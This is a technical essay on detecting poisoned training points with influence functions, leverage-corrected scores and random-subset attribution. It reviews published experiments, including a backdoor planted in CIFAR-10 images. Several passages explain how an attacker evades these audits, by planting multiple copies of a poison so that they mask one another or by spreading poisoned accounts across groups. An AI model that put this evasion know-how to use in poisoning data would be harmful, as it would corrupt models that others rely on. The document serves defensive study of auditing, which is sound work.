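Leverage is high when a model has many parameters for each training point, since the average leverage in an unpenalised least-squares fit is the ratio of parameters to points. One of Rubinstein and Hopkins's datasets has 40,000 film reviews and 512 features, a ratio of 0.013. Their version of the Enron spam data has 4,137 emails and 3,294 features, a ratio of 0.80. Their dog and fish dataset has more features (2,048) than images (1,800), so without a penalty the model could fit every label exactly and every residual would be zero. These ratios are only a rough guide because the models were logistic regressions with a mild penalty.

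Models were trained on smaller and smaller random samples of the film reviews to show that influence functions get worse with fewer training points per parameter.

Weak regularisation has a similar effect. A penalty on large parameters adds curvature in every direction, so each training point supplies a smaller share of the total. If a poison supplies 9 units of curvature in its own direction, and the other points and the penalty together supply 1, its leverage is 9/10, or 0.9. Strengthening the penalty by 8 units lowers the leverage to 9/18, or 0.5, and strengthening it by 80 units instead lowers it to 9/90, or 0.1. On the dog and fish images, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the influence function became accurate only under strong regularisation. A strong penalty also protects the model by limiting how far one point can change the prediction, but it makes the model fit the honest data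 less closely.

Even in a large and well-regularised data set, an unusual input can have high leverage. Dorseuil and colleagues derive a formula for the case in which the other inputs come from a bell-shaped distribution. With n training points and d coefficients, the leverage is approximately

h ≈ D / (D + n − d)

where D is the squared distance of the input from the centre of the data, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. A typical input has D close to d, so its leverage is close to the average, d/n. With 100 coefficients and 10,000 points, an input would have to lie about 30 times as far out as a typical one to reach a leverage of 0.9. With only 200 points, three times as far is enough.

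More data normally lowers leverage. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) uses the bound h ≤ R²/(nμ), where R is the maximum input length and μ measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least. If R and μ stay fixed, the bound falls in proportion to 1/n. But μ can be tiny if some feature is almost always zero, and the bound then guarantees very little.

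Data with many rare categories often have this problem. *Generalized AKM* (2026), a paper on how much of the variation in wages comes from workers and how much from their employers, notes that leverage is high for small firms and for workers who rarely appear in the data. The model has a separate parameter for each worker and each firm, and one or two observations may almost entirely determine a parameter's value. Similarly, in a spam filter that counts words, one training email may almost entirely determine the parameter for a word that occurs in no other email.

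An attacker who writes the target can deliberately include such a word. Suppose the target contains a made-up word that appears in no other email, and the filter is now a logistic regression. Without the poison, its output on the target, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, is −2, which corresponds to a 12% chance that the email is legitimate. The attacker adds a copy labelled as legitimate. For simplicity, let only the made-up word's weight change, with a penalty of 0.005 times its square. Training raises this weight from 0 to 4.95, so the output rises to 2.95 and the probability to 95%. The filter now fits the poison well, and the influence function predicts that removing it would lower the output by only 0.87, leaving the probability at 89%. But if the auditor deletes the copy and retrains, the word's weight returns to 0 and the probability to 12%.

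## Correcting the score for leverage

The influence function divides by the curvature of the whole training loss, including the deleted point's contribution. One step of Newton's method on the remaining loss uses only the remaining curvature. For least squares and logistic regression, this is the same as dividing the influence function by 1 minus the point's leverage, so an auditor who already has influence scores needs little extra work to correct them.

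### One Newton step

Deleting point i subtracts its loss ℓᵢ from the total loss. At the trained parameters θ̂, the gradients of all the points sum to zero, so the gradients of the remaining points sum to −gᵢ. The Hessian of the remaining loss is H − Hᵢ, where Hᵢ is the Hessian of ℓᵢ.

Newton's method replaces a function with the quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current position, then jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. One jump from θ̂ changes the parameters by

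NSᵢ = (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹ gᵢ

This is the Newton-step estimate of the removal effect. The influence function is the same expression with H in place of H − Hᵢ. If the remaining loss is quadratic, as in least squares, the Newton step gives the retrained model exactly.

Inverting a new matrix for every training point would take far too long, but in many models it isn't necessary. If the model's output is xᵀθ, the gradient of a point's loss is a number times its input, gᵢ = aᵢxᵢ, and its Hessian is cᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. Here aᵢ and cᵢ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this simple kind:

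(H − cᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + cᵢ H⁻¹xᵢxᵢᵀH⁻¹ / (1 − hᵢ), with hᵢ = cᵢ xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

Multiplying both sides by xᵢ turns the second term into H⁻¹xᵢ · hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). Adding H⁻¹xᵢ gives H⁻¹xᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), and multiplying by aᵢ gives

RIFᵢ = IFᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

Rubinstein and Hopkins call this the rescaled influence function, or RIF. In least squares cᵢ is 1, so hᵢ is the ordinary leverage. For the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10, the influence function predicts that removing the 10 will lower the mean by 1.25. Dividing that by 1 − 1/4 gives 1.67, the actual fall.

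For a single point, RIF and the Newton step are the same, and statisticians were using the Newton step for logistic regression by 1981. Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed adding up the single-point steps to estimate the effect of removing a set. They believed this was new in 2025, but in their 2026 paper they list three other recent works that take the same approach. In one of these, *Newfluence*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) derived the same factor from the theory of models with about as many parameters as training points.

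### Scoring a logistic regression

In logistic regression the second derivative cᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the label +1. This is largest, at 1/4, when the model is undecided, and close to zero when it is confident either way. The auditor can compute the corrected scores as follows:

1. Train the model until the gradients, including that of the penalty, sum to almost exactly zero.
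2. Compute pᵢ and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for every training point.
3. Add up pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ over all training points, add the second derivatives of the penalty, and invert the sum to get H⁻¹.
4. For each point, compute H⁻¹xᵢ and from it the leverage hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ.
5. Compute the influence function as before and divide it by 1 − hᵢ.
6. Multiply by the gradient of the quantity f and rank the points.

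If f is the filter's raw output on a known target, the score is

−yᵢ · qᵢ · (xₜᵀH⁻¹xᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

This is the earlier formula, with the same qᵢ, divided by 1 − hᵢ.

Step 1 matters more here than for the plain score. A well-fitted poison has a tiny gradient, and the correction multiplies it by 10 or more, along with any error left over from incomplete training. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained their models with a very strict stopping criterion. An error in the leverage matters most when the leverage is high. If the true value is 0.99 and the auditor estimates 0.98, the corrected score is half what it should be.

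The correction is undefined for least squares with more features than points and no penalty. Every residual is then 0 and every leverage is 1, so the formula gives 0/0. A small penalty prevents this.

Two of Rubinstein and Hopkins's datasets each have 9,600 training points with 2,048 features. At that size, multiplying H⁻¹ by every input takes about 40 billion multiplications, roughly as many as building H, and an ordinary computer can do that in seconds. Inverting a separate 2,048 × 2,048 matrix for each point would take about 2,000 times as many. Rubinstein and Hopkins report that the additional running time was negligible in all their experiments.

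The shortcut also works when each point adds a low-rank matrix to the Hessian, as in a classifier with a few classes. It takes a lot of computation when the model is too large for H⁻¹ to fit in memory. If the target is known, computing the plain scores for all training points then requires approximately solving only one linear system in H, but computing the leverages requires solving one per training point.

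### The mislabelled copy again

In the least-squares spam filter, the mislabelled copy has a leverage of 0.9, and the influence function estimated that removing it would lower the target's prediction of +0.8 by only 0.18. Dividing by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 gives 1.8, so RIF predicts −1, exactly what retraining gives. The clean email that had ranked above the copy has a leverage of 0.3, so its score rises only from 0.20 to 0.286, and the copy now ranks first by a wide margin.

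The correction is also exact for the logistic filter with the made-up word. The copy's leverage is about 0.82, so the correction multiplies the predicted fall in the output, 0.87, by 5.7 to give the true fall, 4.95. It is exact here because no other email contains the word, so after the deletion only the penalty acts on the word's weight, and the penalty is quadratic. The correction is not normally exact for logistic loss, which is not quadratic.

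When the auditor doesn't know the target, the choice of f matters. If f is each point's own loss, the copy's plain self-influence is 0.036, although removing the copy raises its loss by 1.98. Dividing by 1 − h increases the score to 0.36, which is still less than a fifth of the true effect. The remaining error arises because the score treats the loss as linear, but the loss is quadratic and removing the copy changes its prediction a lot. A clean email with a leverage of 0.1 and a residual of 2 gets a corrected score of 0.44, so it still ranks above the poison.

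Zou and colleagues avoid this by computing the estimated parameters and evaluating the loss there, instead of multiplying by its gradient. This gives exactly 1.98 for the poison and 0.47 for the clean email, so the poison ranks higher. Rubinstein and Hopkins also evaluated their quantities at the estimated parameters and found that it made little difference. But their experiments removed sets of points, and the difference should be greatest for a single point with very high leverage. An auditor who prefers to keep the simple formula can use the raw output as f, because it is linear in the parameters.

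### How well the correction predicts retraining

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the estimates on six datasets. For most of them, a pretrained network turned each input into a list of features. They kept the network frozen and trained only a logistic regression on the features, with a mild penalty. The Enron emails needed no network because their features were word counts.

| Dataset | Task | Training points n | Features d | d/n | Test accuracy |
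|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sound | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 | 83.0% |
| Cat vs Dog | Small photographs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 | 80.9% |
| Truck vs Automobile | Small photographs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 | 92.7% |
| DogFish | Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 | 98.3% |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 | 96.1% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 40,000 | 512 | 0.013 | 87.7% |

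The main comparison used every dataset except IMDB. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed sets containing between 0.1% and 5% of the training points, which for the photographs of trucks and cars means between about 10 and 480 images. They chose the sets in three ways:

- Some were clusters: they picked a training point at random and took the points nearest to it, measured either by all the features together or by one feature.
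- Some consisted of influential points: to get a set of k points, they took the 2k points with the highest scores and kept a random half.
- The rest were random.

For each selection method, they made 40 sets, each a different size. They then retrained the model without each set and compared the actual change with the changes predicted by the influence function, RIF and a full Newton step for the whole set.

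They measured the change in three quantities. The first was the total probability that the model gave to one class over a selection of test points, half chosen for their high loss and half at random. The second was the total loss on the same points. The third, which they call self-loss, was the loss on the original training set, including the removed points.

In scatter plots of predicted against actual change, the RIF predictions lie close to the diagonal in nearly every case, and close to those of the full Newton step. The influence function usually underestimates the change. RIF's advantage is unlikely to be specific to one dataset, because these results hold for images, sound and email, and for sets chosen in different ways.

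Two features of the design limit what an auditor can conclude about lone poisons. First, the sets usually contain many points, so a few points with extreme leverage would have little effect on the totals. Second, Rubinstein and Hopkins picked the influential points with the plain influence function to keep their results comparable with earlier work. A point with high leverage and a tiny residual gets a low plain score, so this selection would tend to leave out the points that need the largest correction.

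This comparison included the sets of cat and dog photographs that the influence function put in the wrong order. For one of the three quantities, sets with larger predicted effects often had smaller actual effects. Leverage can cause this. Suppose one set has a predicted effect of 8 and its points have leverage 0.2, while another has a predicted effect of 6 and its points have leverage 0.6. Correcting for leverage changes the predicted effects to 10 and 15, which reverses the order. RIF remained accurate on Cat vs Dog.

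Rubinstein and Hopkins measured self-loss in the tests that varied the number of film reviews and, on DogFish, the strength of the penalty. With fewer reviews and with a weak penalty, the influence function did badly, but RIF stayed close to the result of retraining.

Rubinstein and Hopkins note that RIF made visible errors on ESC-50 and on some of the reduced versions of IMDB. The ratio of features to training points can't fully explain the errors on ESC-50, because that ratio is much higher for Enron and DogFish.

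Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) identify one source of error for large random sets. Removing 5% of the points at random also removes about 5% of the curvature in every direction, but each single-point step accounts only for the loss of its own point. They propose multiplying the sum of these steps by n/(n − k) when k of the n points are removed. On IMDB and on simulated data with 65,536 points, this made the estimate for random sets about as accurate as a full Newton step, while plain RIF was clearly worse for large sets. The factor is the same for all sets of a given size, so it doesn't change their ranking, and it is almost exactly 1 for a single point.

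Zou and colleagues come closer to an auditor's task in their simulations because they remove one training point at a time and check the ranking. They trained a logistic regression on 250, 500 or 1,000 generated points, with twice as many features as points. For each of 100 new inputs, they ranked the training points by their estimated effect on the input's loss and compared the result with the true ranking.

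With a weak penalty, Kendall's τ was 0.88 for the influence function, so it ordered about 94% of all pairs correctly. For the corrected score, τ was 0.99 or 1.00. The average leverage in these simulations works out to about 0.69, so the influence function underestimated a typical effect by well over half but still produced a fairly good ranking. With a strong penalty, the average leverage was about 0.05, and both rankings were perfect.

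But all their training points came from the same bell-shaped distribution, so their leverages were similar, and none was a poison. They also prove that the corrected estimate becomes accurate as the numbers of points and features grow together. The proof assumes that the new input is independent of the training data, which is false for a target if the attacker has put a copy of it in that data.

### When even the Newton step is wrong

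A Newton step updates the Hessian for the deleted point but keeps the curvature of all the other points as it was in the poisoned model. In logistic regression, a point's curvature depends on its predicted probability p through the factor p(1 − p), which, as Rubinstein and Hopkins note, shrinks exponentially as the logit moves away from zero. If removing a poison makes the model much more confident about other points, their curvature shrinks, and the true change is larger than the Newton step predicts. If the model becomes less confident about them, the Newton step can predict too large a change.

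A small change to the made-up word example shows how serious this can be. Suppose one clean spam email also contains the word. If the word had no weight, the filter's output would be −6 on that email and −2 on the target. As before, only the word's weight changes, with the same penalty. Training on the clean email and the mislabelled copy gives the word a weight of 3.82.

| | Output on the target | Probability that it is legitimate |
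|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 1.82 | 86% |
| Influence function's forecast without the copy | 1.19 | 77% |
| RIF's forecast without the copy | 0.44 | 61% |
| Retrained without the copy | −2.20 | 10% |

RIF is closer than the influence function, but it still wrongly predicts that the email would get through. In the poisoned model, the clean email has an output of −2.18 and a curvature of 0.091. After retraining, its output is −6.20 and its curvature is 0.002. The Newton step assumes the curvature stays at 0.091, so it stops much too early.

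Taking more Newton steps fixes this, provided that each one recomputes the curvature at the new parameters. In this example, a second step lowers the output to −0.97, which puts the forecast on the right side of zero, and a third lowers it to −1.99. Each extra step needs a new Hessian, which is practical for a few dozen suspects but not for the whole training set. An auditor could take extra steps for the points with the highest leverage as well as those with the highest scores, because a poison's score may be too low to make it a suspect. For a handful of points, retraining is simpler.

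Earlier proofs that the Newton step is accurate assumed that the loss curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Logistic loss doesn't, and a small penalty guarantees only a little curvature, so the error bounds were too loose to be useful. Rubinstein and Hopkins instead used local conditions, requiring that the remaining loss curve enough around where the step lands and that its Hessian not change much along the way. In the example above, the curvature, including the penalty, falls by almost two thirds during the step, from 0.101 to 0.037. An auditor can check any suspect the same way by recomputing p(1 − p) for the remaining points at the estimated parameters.

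### The poisoning experiment

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the mislabelled copy itself on the Truck vs Automobile data. They picked a test image at random, added it with the wrong label to the 9,600 training images, and trained a logistic regression on 2,048 features from a frozen ResNet-50 network. They then used the influence function and RIF to predict how removing the added image would change the model's raw output on that image, and retrained without it to measure the actual change.

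They plot the results for several images, including a car labelled as a truck. The influence function tended to underestimate the change, and RIF came much closer. This is direct evidence that the correction works on real features with exactly this poison, where the loss isn't quadratic, so the exact result for least squares doesn't apply.

In the abstract of the published paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins go further and describe attacks that "would fool IF-based detections but would be detected by RIF". But the experiment measured how accurately each method estimated the effect of one image that the researchers already knew to be the poison. An auditor would have to find that image among 9,600 others. The paper doesn't report a detection threshold, a false-positive rate, or where the poison ranked among the clean images.

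Underestimating a poison's score hides it only if clean images rank above it. A better estimate doesn't guarantee detection, because the correction raises the scores of clean images too. *Delta-Influence* reports that even leading influence methods often fail to trace abnormal behaviour in deep networks to the poisons that caused it.

For least squares, we can calculate how much the correction should help when the target is known. If the copy has leverage 0.9, no other training point can have a cross-leverage with the target above 0.3. Removing a clean email changes the target's prediction by the email's cross-leverage with the target times its deleted residual. Removing the copy changes the prediction by 1.8, so a clean email would need a deleted residual above 6 to outrank it. With labels of +1 and −1 and predictions mostly in between, deleted residuals rarely go much above 2, so the copy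 should rank first.

But an auditor who reads the top 20 points would normally find this copy with the plain influence function too. When the target is known, the influence function fails only if the leverage is extreme or the auditor looks at very few points. In this case, the second half of the abstract's claim is better supported than the first.

The correction should make more difference when the target is unknown and the auditor ranks points by self-influence. With the loss evaluated at the estimated parameters, a clean email of ordinary leverage can no longer outrank the copy by having a large residual. But a rare, honest email gets the same score as the poison if it has leverage 0.9 and a label that a model trained on the rest of the data would not predict. The only legitimate Portuguese email in the data could be such a case. Removing it would change the model's prediction for it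 just as much, so no estimate of the removal effect can distinguish it from the poison. The false-positive rate depends on how many such points the data contain, and the experiment on trucks and cars doesn't measure that.

### A test of detection

A researcher could settle the question with the same images. They could pick 300 test images that the clean model classifies correctly. For each one, they would add a mislabeled copy to the training set, train the model, and record whether the prediction flipped. Only the copies that flipped it are successful attacks. The researcher would then score all 9,601 training images with the influence function and with RIF, and note the poison's rank under each. They should make each ranking twice, once by influence on the known target and once by self-influence.

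For each score, the researcher should use data without a planted poison to find the threshold that flags, say, 10 of the 9,600 original images, and then count how many successful poisons exceed it. Both methods would then produce the same number of false alarms, and the difference in recall would show what the correction adds. With 300 successful attacks, a recall near 80% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The researcher may need to start with more than 300 targets to get that many successes.

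Rubinstein and Hopkins chose their targets at random, whereas an attacker would look for a target whose copy has high leverage, so the researcher should break down the results by leverage. The researcher should also look at the clean images that RIF flags, because some may be mislabelled. The comparison should include simpler rankings, such as by training loss or by leverage alone, since a score that doesn't outperform them isn't worth the extra computation.

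This would not take unusual resources. Each attack needs one training run and one round of scoring, and all the experiments in the 2025 paper together took less than 100 hours on one server.

A good result would still apply only to attackers who plant a single copy and don't adapt to the audit. Rubinstein and Hopkins say they don't expect RIF to be "a secure general defense against data poisoning". The correction brings the score closer to the true leave-one-out effect, but an attacker can make that effect small by planting several copies. Even an auditor who retrained the model without each training point in turn would miss those copies.

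## Finding poisons that hide one another

Removing one of several copies of a poison changes the prediction little because the others maintain it. This problem, called masking, affects any ranking by leave-one-out effects, including RIF. To find such poisons, the auditor has to consider removing several points at once.

### Two copies of the target

In the least-squares spam filter, the clean model predicts −1 for the target, and adding one copy of the target labelled +1 raises this to +0.8. The copy has leverage 0.9 because it supplies 9 of the 10 units of curvature in its own direction. A second, identical copy adds another 9 units, for a total of 19, so each copy now has leverage 9/19, or 0.474. Together they move the prediction 18/19 of the way from −1 to +1. The prediction is then +0.895, which leaves each copy with a residual of 0.105.

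Deleting one copy and retraining lowers the prediction by only 0.095, back to +0.8, while deleting both lowers it by 1.895, to −1.

| Method | Predicted fall when both copies go |
|---|---|
| Influence function, summed | 0.100 |
| RIF, summed | 0.189 |
| Newton step for the pair | 1.895 |
| Retraining | 1.895 |

RIF's score for each copy is exact, but the two scores add up to a tenth of the true effect. An auditor who trusted the sum would expect the prediction to stay at about +0.71 and the email to get through.

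A formula for least squares that Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* makes it easy to compare the three estimates. Removing a group of points lowers the target's prediction by

cᵀ (I − M)⁻¹ r

where r lists the group's residuals, c lists its cross-leverages with the target, and M is a square table with the points' leverages on the diagonal and their cross-leverages with each other elsewhere. For the two copies, every entry of M and c is 0.474. The matrix (I − M)⁻¹ turns each residual of 0.105 into 2, the residual that the copies would have if neither had been in the training data. The influence function leaves the matrix out and uses 0.105. RIF keeps only the diagonal of M, which gives 0.2, the residual when one copy is missing and the other is still there.

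If m copies each supply s units of curvature (here, s = 9) and the rest of the data supplies one unit in total, the copies' residual in the fitted model is 1/(1 + ms) of what it would be with all m copies deleted. The true effect of deleting them is then 1 + ms times the sum of their influence functions and 1 + (m − 1)s times the sum of their RIFs.

| Copies | Prediction | Leverage of each | True effect of removing all | Summed IF | Summed RIF |
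|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 1.800 | 0.180 | 1.800 |
| 2 | 0.895 | 0.474 | 1.895 | 0.100 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 0.929 | 0.321 | 1.929 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.196 | 1.957 | 0.043 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.978 | 0.099 | 1.978 | 0.022 | 0.024 |

With ten copies, the two estimates almost agree, so an auditor who compares them to see whether leverage matters would find nothing wrong. Each copy's leverage is also unremarkable, since the average leverage in a model with 1,000 coefficients and 10,000 emails is 0.1.

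### What masking does to the ranking

With one copy of the poison in the training data, the effect under RIF was 1.8 for that copy and 0.286 for the clean email from the earlier example. After the attacker adds a second copy, the clean email's effect is 0.143 and each copy's is 0.095, so the clean email ranks first. Retraining without each point in turn would give the same order.

As with a single copy, knowing the target gives the auditor some protection. Of the clean emails with a deleted residual of 1, at most two can outrank a pair of copies under RIF. The limit rises to 10 for three copies, 38 for five and 186 for ten. An auditor who reads the top 20 would therefore find two or three copies, but could miss a larger group.

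When the target is unknown, two copies of a poison are enough to seriously weaken detection. Removing the only copy of a poison raises the loss on that copy by 1.98, but removing one of two raises it by only 0.014. Removing any clean email with leverage 0.1 and a residual above about 0.35 raises the loss on that email by more than 0.014.

Finding most of the copies doesn't help much either. If the auditor deletes nine out of ten, the prediction falls from +0.978 to +0.8 and the email still gets through.

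Copies also give the attacker more targets to choose from. One copy can flip a target that the clean model predicts as −1 only if its leverage is above 0.5, while m copies can flip it if ms is above 1. If s is 0.1, a single copy has leverage 0.09 and raises the prediction only to −0.82, but twenty copies raise it to +0.33. Removing all twenty lowers the prediction by 1.33, while removing one lowers it by 0.023. The summed RIFs come to 0.46, barely better than the 0.44 from plain influence functions, because RIFs correct for leverage and each copy's leverage is only 0.03.

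### When single-point scores add up

Rubinstein and Hopkins proved a theorem in 2025 that limits how far the summed RIFs can be from the Newton step for the whole group. For a group of k points and a quantity f, the two estimates of the change in f differ by at most

k² η (1 + 2C_R)(ε + C_R C_ℓ δ), provided that k ≤ 1/(2δC_R)

The constants come from four assumptions, which are easiest to read in the least-squares case:

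- Every point's loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downward.
- No single point dominates the fit. C_R is at least 1/(1 − h) for every leverage h, so it covers the largest factor by which RIF rescales any score. C_ℓ is a ceiling on the size of a point's residual times the square root of its leverage.
- Different points have little to do with each other, a condition known as cross-sample incoherence. δ is a ceiling on the cross-leverage between any two points, and ε is a ceiling on that cross-leverage times a residual.
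- No point has much hold on f. If f is the target's prediction, η is a ceiling on the target's cross-leverage with any training point.

The factor k² arises because each of RIF's k separate steps leaves out the curvature that would be lost by removing the other k − 1 points. The theorem holds because each omission is small when the points are nearly unrelated.

On random data, cross-leverages are usually small. Rubinstein and Hopkins analyze least squares with n bell-shaped inputs and d features, where n is larger than d by at least a constant factor. The cross-leverages are around √d/n, and RIF stays close to the Newton step as long as k, the number of points removed, is well below n/√d. An earlier theorem about plain influence functions applies only when k is below about n/d². With 10,000 points and 100 features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits are 1,000 removed points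 for RIF and one for plain influence functions.

Identical copies violate cross-sample incoherence as much as possible, because the cross-leverage between two copies equals the leverage of either. For the pair in the spam filter, δ is at least 0.474 and C_R is at least 1.9. The theorem then requires k to be at most 0.56, which rules out even a group of one.

More generally, in least squares, the theorem never covers a set of two or more identical copies that has flipped a target predicted as −1. Suppose there are m ≥ 2 copies, and the auditor wants to remove all of them. Each copy has leverage s/(1 + ms), and substituting this into the condition on k shows that the theorem applies only if ms is at most m/(m + 1), which is less than 1. But the attack on such a target succeeds only if ms is greater than 1.

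### Random removals and worst-case removals

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) work out how quickly the errors grow with the number of points removed, for logistic regression on n points with d independent, normally distributed features. The table gives the size of each gap in the estimated parameters, multiplied by n² and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The entries for RIF and its variant are upper limits.

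| Gap | Random set of k points | Worst set of k points |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retraining | kd | k² + kd |
| Influence function and Newton step | k√(kd) + d√(kd) | k² + d√(kd) |
| RIF and Newton step | kd + k√(kd) | k² + kd |
| Doubly rescaled RIF and Newton step | kd | k² + kd |

With a million points, 100 features (d) and a random set of four points (k), the Newton step's error is proportional to 400 and the influence function's to about 2,080, roughly five times as much. The Newton step's advantage holds whenever d is much larger than k. For the worst set, when k is much larger than d, k² dominates every entry in the column, so the methods' rates no longer differ much.

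The doubly rescaled variant multiplies the RIF sum by n/(n − k), which does not correct for masking. For two copies among 10,000 emails, the factor is 1.0002, so the RIF sum of 0.189 barely changes.

Rubinstein and Hopkins describe RIF as almost as accurate as the Newton step for "adversarial drop-sets", which could give an auditor false confidence. Their adversary chooses which of the random points to remove but cannot change the points themselves. No two points in data like theirs are nearly identical, so even the worst drop-set contains nothing like a planted pair of near-duplicates.

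The results also require k and d to be far below √n. The Enron emails have 3,294 features, so n would have to be far more than 10.8 million, but the dataset has only 4,137 emails. None of the six datasets in the 2025 paper meets the condition. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect the behaviour to change abruptly outside this range, and they conjecture that the rates for random sets still hold with small changes.

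### Twenty poisons in a network

In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had already seen signs of this problem in a deep network. They planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by adding a red square to 20 of 49,970 training images so that the network would give a chosen label to any image with the square. They ranked the training images by their influence on the average loss over 20 test images with the square. Only 2 of the 20 poisons were in the top 190.

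That is about 26 times as many as a random choice would find, but it still misses 90% of the poisons. Influence functions are unreliable in deep networks, so inaccurate scores might have fully explained the misses. To check, Lin and colleagues measured leave-one-out effects directly by training 39 networks, each without one image. The images they left out were the ten highest-scoring, the ten lowest-scoring and every remaining poison. Many of the poisons had effects nearly as small as those of clean images. Lin and colleagues concluded that a more precise estimate of the leave-one-out effect would not be enough to find the poisons.

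With one network per deleted image, chance differences between training runs may have hidden some real effects. But a related experiment supports the same conclusion. Using 50 poisons, Lin and colleagues removed random parts of the training set and recorded how strongly the network still predicted the attacker's label on a poisoned test image. Removing up to half the data made no difference. With half removed, about 25 poisons would remain, evidently enough for the backdoor to work, so no single one of the 50 was necessary.

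### Training on random subsets

Lin and colleagues instead ask what a training point adds when many of the others are missing. Their method has five steps:

1. Pick an inclusion probability p at random from a few values, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.
2. Include each training point with probability p, and train a network on the resulting subset.
3. Record the network's score for the suspicious prediction, and repeat with many subsets.
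4. Fit a regression that predicts this score from which points were in the subset. They use the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.
5. Flag the points with large positive coefficients.

Each coefficient estimates the point's average marginal effect, the mean change in the score from adding the point to a random subset. If p were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this average would be the Shapley value, a game-theory measure of each player's contribution to a joint result.

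The two copies in the spam filter show why this gets around masking. If we keep the clean emails fixed for simplicity, adding one copy raises the prediction by 0.095 when the other copy is in the subset and by 1.8 when it is missing. The other copy is missing half the time with the four values of p above, so the average increase is 0.947, ten times the leave-one-out effect.

To set the cut-off in step 5, Lin and colleagues give every training point a dummy version that is included at random in the same way but has no effect on training. If some dummies get large coefficients, some innocent points will too, so the cut-off has to rise. Raising it keeps the expected share of false alarms low.

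They tested the method with networks trained from scratch on each subset. In the handwriting data, they treated all the images from one person as a unit.

| Data and attack | Units | Poisoned units | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trigger | 49,970 images | 20 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger | 50,000 images | 50 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Poison Frogs | 4,960 images | 10 | 96.1% | 100% |
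| EMNIST handwriting, wrong labels | 3,578 writers | 10 | 100% | 78.9% |

The first row comes from the same attack that defeated influence functions. The method found about 12 of the 20 poisons (58.8% recall) with very few false alarms. That gives the auditor a good lead, but the remaining eight might keep the backdoor working, so the auditor would still have to delete the suspects and retrain to check.

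Recall depends heavily on the choice of p. When Lin and colleagues used p = 0.5 for every subset in the attack with 50 poisons, recall dropped from 54.4% to 3.2%. This fits the earlier finding that half the poisons are enough to sustain the attack, so adding one more makes a difference only when the subset is small.

The method takes a lot of computation. The number of networks it needs grows with the number of poisons times the logarithm of the size of the training set. On large datasets this is far fewer than one network per training point, but it still meant training about 2,500 networks for 20 poisons and 12,500 for 50. At the reported 108.5 seconds per network, training 12,500 one after another would take almost 16 days. Starting from the already trained network and adjusting it on each subset cut the time to 7.9 seconds per network but made the results noisier. With 20 poisons, recall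 fell to 0.8% until the researchers used six times as many networks. An auditor can reuse the same networks to investigate any number of suspicious predictions, but has to guess how many networks are enough, because the formula depends on the number of poisons, which Lin and colleagues knew.

Grouping data by source means the search needs much less computation. Lin and colleagues took Amazon reviews by 307,159 users, poisoned 15 users' reviews, and sorted the users into 308 groups by when they first posted. They looked for suspicious groups first, then for suspicious users inside them. With 1,588 networks, they found 60% of the poisoned users with almost no false alarms. When they searched over individual users with the same number of networks, they found none. The grouped search was easier because all the poisoned users belonged to just two groups, and an attacker who spread the 15 accounts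 over many groups would be harder to find.

### Searching for the most influential set

An auditor could also search directly for the k training points whose removal together would change the prediction most. Checking every possible set is feasible only for small cases. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that trying all sets of 10 out of 100 points would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set, and sets of 11 would take four and a half years.

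In 2020 Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager proposed a shortcut and used it to test whether the conclusions of economic studies depended on a few observations. According to Hu and colleagues, the method selects the points with the largest influence scores, which assumes that the points' combined effect is the sum of their individual effects.

Hu and colleagues prove that the shortcut can fail in ordinary linear regression. Because it ignores leverage, it can pick the wrong point even when choosing only one. Correcting each score for leverage gives the same scores as RIF in least squares, but they prove that the corrected ranking can still fail for groups. They identify two causes of this group failure.

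One is amplification, where removing a group has a much larger effect than the single effects suggest. Masked copies are the extreme case. In one of their examples, two neighbouring points with large residuals have the largest single effects, but removing a different pair, which has high leverage and smaller single effects, changes the prediction more.

The other cause is cancellation, in which removing either of two points alone may shift the prediction in the same direction, but removing both shifts it less than removing only one. This can mislead an auditor who deletes the top few suspects together, because deleting a clean point can offset part of the effect of deleting a poison.

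A natural improvement is to delete the top point, recompute all the scores, and repeat. In experiments that included classification and neural networks, Hu and colleagues found that this adaptive search did better than a fixed ranking. Around the same time, Jenny Huang, Broderick and three others also studied the errors of additive scores and adaptive search in linear regression.

Adaptive search works well for a pair of copies, since deleting one reveals the other's effect. But it has to delete the first copy while that copy's effect still looks small. With ten copies, deleting the first eight lowers the prediction by only 0.083 in total, so the search may start by deleting clean emails instead.

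Konrad and Kuschnig give a five-point example in which greedy search fails. One point has the largest effect on the slope of the fitted line, so the search removes it first and can't put it back. The best set of three points to remove doesn't include that point, and removing that set makes the line flat.

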